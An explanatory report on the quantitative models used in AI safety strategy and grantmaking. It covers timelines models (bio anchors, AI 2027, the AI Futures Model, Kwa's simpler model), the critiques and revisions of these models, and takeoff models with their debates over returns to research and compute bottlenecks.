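# How robust are the quantitative models behind AI safety strategy and grantmaking?

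## What are these models, and what would make one robust?

People who work to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have to act before they know when it will arrive or how it will behave, and many use quantitative models to help. A model here is a set of equations, usually run on a computer, that turns assumptions about computing power, research effort and money into a date, a speed or an estimate of good done. A funder might use one to judge whether a ten-year research programme would finish in time to matter, and a government might use one to judge how soon it needs people who can inspect AI systems. The models rest partly on guesswork, and users can't simply check how often the forecasts come true, because the largest events they forecast have not happened yet. Users can, however, change the assumptions and see how the answer changes. A conclusion or a choice is robust if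 it holds up across all the plausible models.

### Three kinds of model

A timelines model uses trends in computing power, software and AI performance to estimate when AI will reach a specified capability. An influential early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, then projected when developers would have that much. Her median date was about 2050.

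A takeoff model estimates how fast AI will improve, given how much of AI research AI can do and how much progress extra research yields. Tom Davidson built one in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His main input was a guess that training the second AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) as training the first. In his median simulation, that increase took three years. Readers can enter their own guesses in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website by Epoch AI, the research group that coded the model for him.

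A model of an intervention's value estimates the expected benefit of a grant or policy, often per dollar, from its cost, the chance that it works and the difference it would make if it did. Funders use such models to rank options that otherwise have little in common. An AI safety project helps most if it finishes before the systems it concerns arrive, so the inputs often include an arrival date from a timelines model, and an error in that date carries over into the estimate of value.

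Cotra's model, like Davidson's, came out of Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Their influence has spread well beyond it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, describe both models as shaping expectations in research, industry and government. They also report that nobody has systematically replicated either. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, as it discloses; the researchers directed and checked the work.)

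The sums that might depend on such models have grown recently. The AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth about $112 billion at that price, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued it some $30 billion lower, based on the last private share price. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, the founders have not settled on recipients, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year.

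Much of the money will go to things other than AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a separate public benefit fund, but Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the company expects its AI safety research to continue in-house and intends the fund for other kinds of giving. Even so, 1% of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, compared with the little more than $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

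### Distributions, medians and Monte Carlo runs

Most modellers give an input a probability distribution rather than a single number, because they are unsure of its true value. A distribution covers a range of possible values and assigns a probability to each part of the range. The median is the value with half of the probability on either side. An 80% interval runs from the value with 10% of the probability below it to the value with 10% above it.

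*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) works this way. One of its inputs is how long the time horizon of AI systems takes to double. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

When a model has several uncertain inputs, it is rarely practical to work out the distribution of the answer by hand, so modellers use Monte Carlo sampling. The computer draws a random value for each input, runs the model and records the answer, then repeats this, typically thousands of times. For example, a quantity might have to double ten times, with a doubling time equally likely to be anything from 4 to 8 months. One draw might be 4.9 months, for a total of 49 months, and the next might be 7.2, for a total of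 72. After enough draws, the median total settles at 60 months, and 80% of the answers fall between 44 and 76.

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. With Lifland's inputs, their simpler model gave a median of 2027 and an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. The interval extends much further after the median than before it, so quoting only the median leaves out the model's 10% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive after 2039.

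The same method allows a sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes one input at a time to see how much the output changes. For example, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses eight parameters to forecast when AI will do 99% of the work of AI research and development. Kwa fixed each parameter in turn at a series of values, drew the others at random, and plotted the median date. The date depended most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to take over a further share of the work. The other parameters had modest effects.

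Kwa calls his input values educated guesses, and such guesses are not unusual in these models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a much larger model of both timelines and takeoff, also draws its inputs at random, and the project says that only some of the values are based on data. Running a model more times shows more precisely what the guesses imply, but adds no evidence for them.

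### Unknown numbers and unknown equations

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing which numbers to put into a model whose equations are taken as given. Structural uncertainty means not knowing which equations, causes or limits the model should contain. The doubling example can show both.

Suppose again that something must double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, and that the first doubling takes 6 months. If every doubling takes that long, the whole process takes 5 years. If the doubling time could be anywhere from 4 to 8 months, the process could take from 3.3 to 6.7 years. That spread is parameter uncertainty, because the doubling time is uncertain but the equation (number of doublings times doubling time) stays the same.

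The equation could be wrong even if the first doubling does take 6 months. Each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before (6 months, then 5.4, then 4.86), in which case ten doublings would take 6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1, or about 39 months. Or each might take 10% more time, since the easy improvements come first, and the total would be 6 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1) / 0.1, or about 96 months.

| Time each doubling takes | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
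|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, then 10% less each time | 16 months | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 6 months every time | 18 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 6 months, then 10% more each time | 20 months | 8 years | 28.6 years |
| Constant, but anywhere from 4 to 8 months | 12 to 24 months | 3.3 to 6.7 years | 6.7 to 13.3 years |

The choice of equation matters more the further a forecast extends beyond the data. Over ten doublings, uncertainty about the doubling time and uncertainty about the equation affect the forecast by roughly similar amounts. Over twenty doublings, a modeller who assumed a constant rate and sampled every doubling time from 4 to 8 months would report a range of 6.7 to 13.3 years, but both of the other equations give answers outside that range.

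It is also hard to tell the equations apart from early data. The three patterns reach their third doubling within four months of one another, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. A constant doubling time of 5.4 months fits the first three doublings of the shrinking pattern almost perfectly, but someone who fitted that rate would expect twenty doublings to take 9 years, while under the shrinking pattern they take 4.4 years.

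The shrinking pattern is a case of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times never add up to more than 6 / 0.1 = 60 months, however many there are. The fortieth doubling takes about three days, and by month 60 the quantity is infinite. No stock of chips, money or finished work can grow like that, so the equation must fail somewhere before month 60, though it doesn't show where. It could still be the best available description of the first ten or twenty doublings. Time horizon differs because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. For that reason, the AI Futures Project defends a trend that eventually runs to infinity.

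The 10% in this example comes from real forecasts by Lifland and Jurkovic, who allowed for these same three patterns. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling being 10% shorter than the last, and 10% to each being 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Each run drew a growth pattern along with the numbers, so uncertainty about the model's structure became one more parameter to sample.

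This is better than relying on one equation, but the result can depend heavily on weights that nobody knows precisely. With Lifland's weights and the first doubling held at 6 months, the median in the twenty-doubling example is 10 years. Shifting six percentage points from the constant pattern to the shrinking one lowers the median to 4.4 years. The simulation also can't sample equations that nobody included. Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly exclude war, pandemics, slowdowns imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and serious disruption to supply chains, so their intervals cover only futures without these events.

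### Robust forecasts and robust decisions

A forecast is robust when the date or speed stays roughly the same across the plausible models, and a decision is robust when the best action does. Either kind of robustness can hold without the other, though people often confuse them.

Suppose a dangerous capability is ten doublings away, and a funder is considering a two-year project to build tests for it. The capability arrives in 3.3, 5 or 8 years depending on the equation, so the tests are ready beforehand in every case. If finishing in time is what matters, the funder can go ahead without knowing which equation is right. But a six-year programme to train new researchers would finish in time only if doubling times lengthen, so that decision depends on which equation is right, and the funder cannot find that out. Even a precise forecast may not settle the decision. If every model gave five years,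 give or take a month, a five-year project might still finish too late.

People who agree on a forecast can also disagree about what to do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently even if they accept the same forecast. They rate the robustness of specific predicted dates for transformative AI as low, but can still recommend some actions with confidence because they sort policies by how much they depend on the date. They consider technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and the means to track AI progress worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it comes early, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it comes late.

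The sorting is plausible, but it rests on argument, since the review does not run the policies through competing models to see which still perform well. The review also concedes that many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, so they are not robust across the full range. Funding an option that does tolerably well in every future also leaves less money for other things, and Sarma and colleagues warn that an appeal to catastrophe, pushed far enough, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Anyone who claims a decision is robust therefore has to name the futures the claim covers and the alternatives the decision beats. A formal method called robust decision making can check such claims by searching many possible futures for the ones in which a plan fails.

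## How far do AI timelines forecasts move when the model's structure changes?

Forecasters rebuilt the leading timelines models several times between 2020 and 2026 and usually published their reasons. Their accounts show, at least roughly, how much of each shift in the forecast dates came from new equations and how much from new input values.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model forecasts when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains that Cotra separately estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when someone could pay for it.

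She used the human brain to estimate the amount of computation needed. It isn't obvious which biological process corresponds to training an AI, so she used six candidates, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The amounts below are in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
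|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power; feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon; feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
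| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon; feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covered the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The horizon in the table is roughly how long an AI model must work before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the forecasting model.

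She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Together, these assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

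Other assumptions moved the date by decades. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's own conservative settings gave a median of 2090 and her aggressive settings gave 2040. An adaptation of her model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* has a median of 2036. Changing the type of model mattered even more. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model starts from base rates for ambitious research goals and uses no theory of what AI requires. Epoch AI put its median beyond 2100, compared with 2052 for biological anchors.

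By 2026 Cotra's date looked about twenty years too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) traces the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. She had based the algorithmic estimate mainly on one paper on image recognition, and wrote that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while her assumptions implied 3.6-fold. At constant rates, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years to close at the slower pace and 12 at the faster.

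The anchors drew much of the criticism but had little effect on the result. The high and low ones roughly cancel, and Alexander reports that keeping only the middle one barely changes the forecast. Cotra varied her assumptions but still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. This may be partly because she entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a fixed value instead of a distribution, a flaw that the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out. As a result, her uncertainty about that rate didn't widen the final range.

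The model's structure also explains part of the miss. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept Cotra's approach but added AI's contribution to AI research, which moved the median about ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved about thirteen years earlier still, to 2030.

### The AI 2027 model

More recent models extend trends in what AI systems can do, instead of comparing them with brains. The best known accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The timelines model behind it is Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of a superhuman coder, with its mix of constant, shrinking and lengthening doubling times. Its simpler version has five steps:

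1. Start in early 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.
2. Choose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose 10 years of human work and Jurkovic 1.5 months.
3. Work out how long the doublings in between would take, given a growth pattern and a first doubling time.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Shorten the total, because AI speeds up AI research along the way. In Lifland's median case the speed-up grows from 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives.

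The third step shows how much the forecast depends on the growth pattern. If a working year has 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's threshold is 10 doublings away and Lifland's is about 16. Reaching them would take 45 and 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but 29 and 37 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The growth pattern therefore moves Lifland's date by three years, before any speed-up from AI. It also changes how much the threshold matters. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant but only 8 if it shrinks.

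The forecasters preferred a more complicated version. It starts with the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine learning research skills. It then extrapolates the horizon to a lower threshold and adds separate guesses for the remaining gaps between doing well on tests and doing the job.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal worked out the model's equations from its code and objected to most of what they contained. Lifland and his colleagues replied point by point in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They conceded several errors but defended the model as a whole.

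The critique focuses on the shrinking pattern, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. This pattern was given 40% to 45% of the probability. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, about 36 doublings further back, and the full simulation still gave a median of 2035. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because their theory ties the ease of each doubling to how capable AI already is. That reply addresses the 15-nanosecond test, but it doesn't explain why doublings should get easier at all.

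The forecasters give two arguments for superexponential growth in AI's time horizon, the length of coding task it can complete. The first is that, with finite effective compute, only superexponential growth can lead to an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length. The second is that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that acquires those skills should improve at many long tasks at once. titotal doubts the second argument because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. titotal also doubts that horizons must ever become infinite. The forecasters now think they gave superexponential growth too little weight.

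Their argument from infinity is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up begins or why the figure should be 10%. Lifland tried to estimate the figure from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied. When he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, he found that each doubling would take about 7% less time than the one before. When he compared weeks with years, he got 30%. If these rates held from the start, the 45-month limit would become 64 months at 7% and 15 months at 30%.

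titotal also ran the model backwards, to see whether it reproduced the past. With the speed-up from AI included, the shrinking curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly and the constant one fitted loosely. The backward run also implied that AI tools had made research in 2022 slower than it would have been without them. The authors traced this to a coding error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program had AI making research 3.06 times as fast, when Lifland had meant it to be 1.87. Correcting the error moved the median nine months later and greatly improved the fit of the shrinking curve. The authors put that largely down to luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

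Even a good fit would have been weak evidence for the model, because METR's series had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two different curves to it, each with three adjustable parameters, and they looked almost the same over the past. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible explanation for the points it missed, gave arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been suitable for their own blog.

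The model also left out uncertainty about two inputs. It fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, which the authors consider unimportant. They are probably right, since a twofold error would add or remove only one doubling. It also fixed the shrinkage at 10%, which matters much more, because Lifland's threshold is 51 months away at 5% and 28 months away at 15%. Lifland had made this rate uncertain in a revision released around the time of the critique.

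Some of titotal's complaints concern gaps between the write-up and the code. The write-up shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which implies that AI will match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027 (80% interval). The code never used that curve. Each forecaster entered his own range instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors answered that they had published these ranges and their reasons for adjusting the curve, but accepted that the text was unclear. They also apologised for a widely shared graph of the time horizon trend, which many readers took for the model's output. The graph came from a separate, simpler calculation, which had an error of its own.

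Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The team fixed every problem the two had raised and a few smaller ones it found itself. These fixes moved the simpler version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to stress-test influential models and publish the results. titotal, a physicist, did some of that work unasked and in spare time, after the forecast had already reached a large audience.

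The two sides disagree most about whether such a model should guide anyone's decisions. titotal thinks a model should first have either a strong theory behind it or a good match with data, and advises people to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The authors reply that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about when AI will arrive. They think a rough model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, and that publishing a model lets others find its mistakes, as titotal did. They also favour robust plans, but say that these must work even if AI arrives soon.

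The exchange supports publishing the model, since nobody could have found the nine-month error if the forecast had rested on unstated intuition. The case for acting on the model's median is much weaker, because the median moved by more than two years after outsiders checked the work.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a replacement model on 30 December 2025. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

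Time horizon is still central to the model, but its growth now depends on effective compute instead of calendar time. The modeller chooses how many orders of magnitude of effective compute the next doubling of the horizon will take, and the ratio by which that amount changes with each further doubling. Lifland's median ratio was 0.92, so each doubling takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before. The modeller also guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put it at 3 years of human work, at an 80% success rate. The model adds up the orders of magnitude for each doubling between the present horizon and that one to get the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives. At Lifland's ratio, 13 doublings would take 8.3 times as many orders of magnitude as the first alone, instead of the 13 times they would take if every doubling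 took the same amount.

The rest of the model calculates how fast effective compute grows. Researchers' work and experiments improve software, and AI adds to that work as it gets better at coding. Growth in chips and staff can slow as money, energy or recruits run short. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute crosses the threshold.

The AI Futures Project compared the new model with the old one using Lifland's median inputs and the old milestone, the superhuman coder. The AI 2027 model gave January 2027 with shrinking doubling times and September 2028 with constant ones. The new model gave December 2031, between three and five years later. The project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

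| Change from the AI 2027 model | Delay | Mainly a change in |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years | Equations |
| Progress requires computing power for experiments as well as staff | 1 year | Equations |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | Numbers |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizon | 1 year | Numbers |

The two-year change has two causes. The old model contained an unnoticed assumption that software improvements never become harder to find, and it overestimated how much AI would help early on, partly because of the error that titotal exposed. By the project's own account, changes to the modelling had moved its forecasts more than anything that had happened in AI since April.

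The new model is still sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve. Kokotajlo prefers superexponential growth, but when he tried a plain exponential and kept his other inputs, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the recent pace of about one doubling every four months would last, the forecast was 2030. A faster doubling rate could therefore offset most of the delay from changing the curve, and a few years of data can't show which combination is right.

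Neither forecaster took the model's output as his final view. Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model, and later corrections supported that adjustment. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

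### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and found that changing one of them could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter is the ratio by which the effective compute needed changes from one doubling of the time horizon to the next. A ratio below 1 produces superexponential growth, a ratio of 1 produces exponential growth, and a ratio above 1 makes each doubling harder than the last. Kwa's range doesn't imply that 2049 is as likely as 2028. Setting the ratio to exactly 1 delayed Kokotajlo's forecast by only five years, so the later date presumably requires doublings that get harder, less favourable values for other parameters, or both. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the ratio.

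His eight-parameter alternative does without time horizon. It follows the efficiency of AI software, S, and the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, f:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

In the first equation, S′ is how fast software efficiency rises, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of tasks AI has automated. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1 / (1 − f) times as much labour, which is twice as much at 50% automation and a hundred times as much at 99%. The exponents α and ζ reflect the diminishing returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. If α is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour per task raises research output only 2.5 times.

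In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, E is the amount of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. v sets how steep the curve is. To go from 50% to 73% automation, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which is between 4.5 and 67 for Kwa's range of 1/v, 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% takes about a thousandfold increase if 1/v is 1.5 and a 240-million-fold increase if it is 4.2. By Kwa's figures, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year in January 2026 (software efficiency 5-fold and computing power 2.6-fold). At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take less than three years in the first case and seven and a half in the second.

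Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that push the date later. First, time horizon has no built-in superexponential growth. Second, AI never automates all of the work, whereas in the AI Futures Model coding becomes fully automated at a certain level of capability. Third, doing more of the automated tasks cannot make up for slow progress on the rest, so the tasks left to humans always limit overall progress. Kwa also assumed that computing power can compensate for scarce labour more easily than in the AI Futures Model, which pushes the date earlier, but Kwa expects this to have little effect.

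The median date for 99% automation was 2032, and in most simulations research output reached 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035. The results depend most on β and 1/v, but setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, delayed the median only to 2034. Slow automation alone delayed the median to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation needed more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa concludes that later dates would require both slow automation and a high β. The split between labour and computing power mattered little because both grow quickly.

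Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model is complex but its conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications". His result supports this for the rough date. When he removed superexponential growth, the full automation of coding and the separate treatment of research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), the model still predicted that AI would do nearly all AI research by the early 2030s. Accepting everything titotal wrote about the shrinking curve is therefore not enough to reject dates in the early 2030s.

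Kwa's model is far from independent of the AI Futures Model. Kwa started from that model, used a similar projection of computing power, and took his other inputs from existing timelines models and from asking around. Both models assume that growth in effective compute will keep increasing automation, so if AI can't automate some part of research, both will be wrong in the same way. They also forecast different milestones, since an Automated Coder could arrive while people still do much of the other research.

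Kwa replaced the uncertainty about superexponential growth with uncertainty about other estimates, including the 5-fold growth in software efficiency and a guess that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. He considers these quantities easier to measure than the shape of the horizon curve, and studies of how much AI speeds up real work could improve the estimates. But he says the two main uncertainties in the date are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to real automation. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

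Kwa goes further and expects any reasonable timelines model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Funders can't ignore those exceptions, because they include most of the ways the forecast could be far too early. The model also doesn't cover takeoff, so its stable date is no evidence of how fast AI would improve afterwards.

### The April 2026 update

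The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the AI Futures Model, moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

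This time the equations stayed the same. METR's revised time horizon measurements showed a faster trend, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1, which removes about one and a half doublings. He made that change because he found Opus 4.6 impressive, so part of the shift came from personal judgment.

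When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's personal median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. A year later, after a rebuild had added up to five years to the model's dates, their medians for the similar Automated Coder were again 2028 and 2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose own date for the superhuman coder was 2032, notes that both had been moving towards its estimate until January, then moved back.

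## Why do takeoff models disagree about how fast AI could improve itself?

A takeoff model starts roughly where a timelines model stops, when AI does most AI research. Better software then lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which improve the software further. If each improvement comes faster than the last without added hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion, but progress slows again if each takes longer. An early form of this loop already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI is speeding up the company's own AI development, though no system can yet develop its successor without people.

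Modellers who agree on all of this still reach very different answers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, think there is about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, more than three years of progress will happen in less than one. Epoch AI, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), considers an explosion driven by software alone unlikely by default. The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how far extra thinking can replace the computing power that experiments need.

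### Diminishing returns to research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, illustrates the loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need 3 months for the first and four AIs need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, the total never exceeds eight months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but Eth and Davidson don't know how far away those limits are.

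Progress keeps a steady pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Economists express this threshold through the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

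growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ, with r = λ / β

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

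The estimates of r are close enough to 1 to leave the question open. Epoch AI had its best data on Stockfish, a chess program whose developers measure the gain from every update, and estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software ranged from 1.1 to 3.5. But it had only one average growth rate for each, and none of the four estimates rules out a value below 1. Eth and Davidson also counted new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training, which raised their range for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power for experiments grew in the past but would not grow in this scenario.

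### Computing power as a ceiling

Most economists who model the need for experiments use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is labour (the thinking that people and AIs do), and α is the weight on computing power. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would raise its ratio of computing power to labour if labour became 1% more expensive relative to computing power. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

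Suppose the weights are equal (α = 0.5) and K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1. Then L grows without limit while K stays at 1. If ρ is −0.2, the term L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2⁵ = 32. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would therefore speed up software progress at most 32-fold. If ρ is −0.5, the limit is 2² = 4-fold. If ρ is zero, the function becomes √(K × L), and Y has no limit. Y also has no limit if ρ is positive.

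| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 96 | 5,000 | No ceiling |

The four rows are nearly the same with ten times the labour, but differ more than a thousandfold with 100,000 times the labour. The ceiling limits the speed of progress, not how good the software can become. Progress stops accelerating when it reaches the ceiling, then slows down because improvements keep getting harder to find.

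### The argument over bottlenecks

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's case against a software explosion, accept that one would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they think progress also needs data from experiments. Of the kinds of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between inputs to AI research, so they used one for labour and capital in American manufacturing, about 0.7. At that value, they argue, self-improvement would die out before software became ten times as efficient. They add that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of a researcher's work without dramatic acceleration, although they wrote this before the speed-ups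 that AI companies reported in 2026.

Erdil and Barnett also expect a different kind of takeoff, in which companies publicly automate ordinary work first and science speeds up later. They argue that research jobs involve running equipment, coordinating with colleagues and managing long projects, so an AI that could do all of a researcher's work could do most other jobs too. Those other jobs are worth far more in total, since they estimate that spending on research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988.

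Davidson responds to the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that an elasticity of 0.7 implies a ceiling of about sixfold, and that published estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings of roughly twofold to a hundredfold. He gives several reasons, of varying strength, to expect a higher ceiling in AI research.

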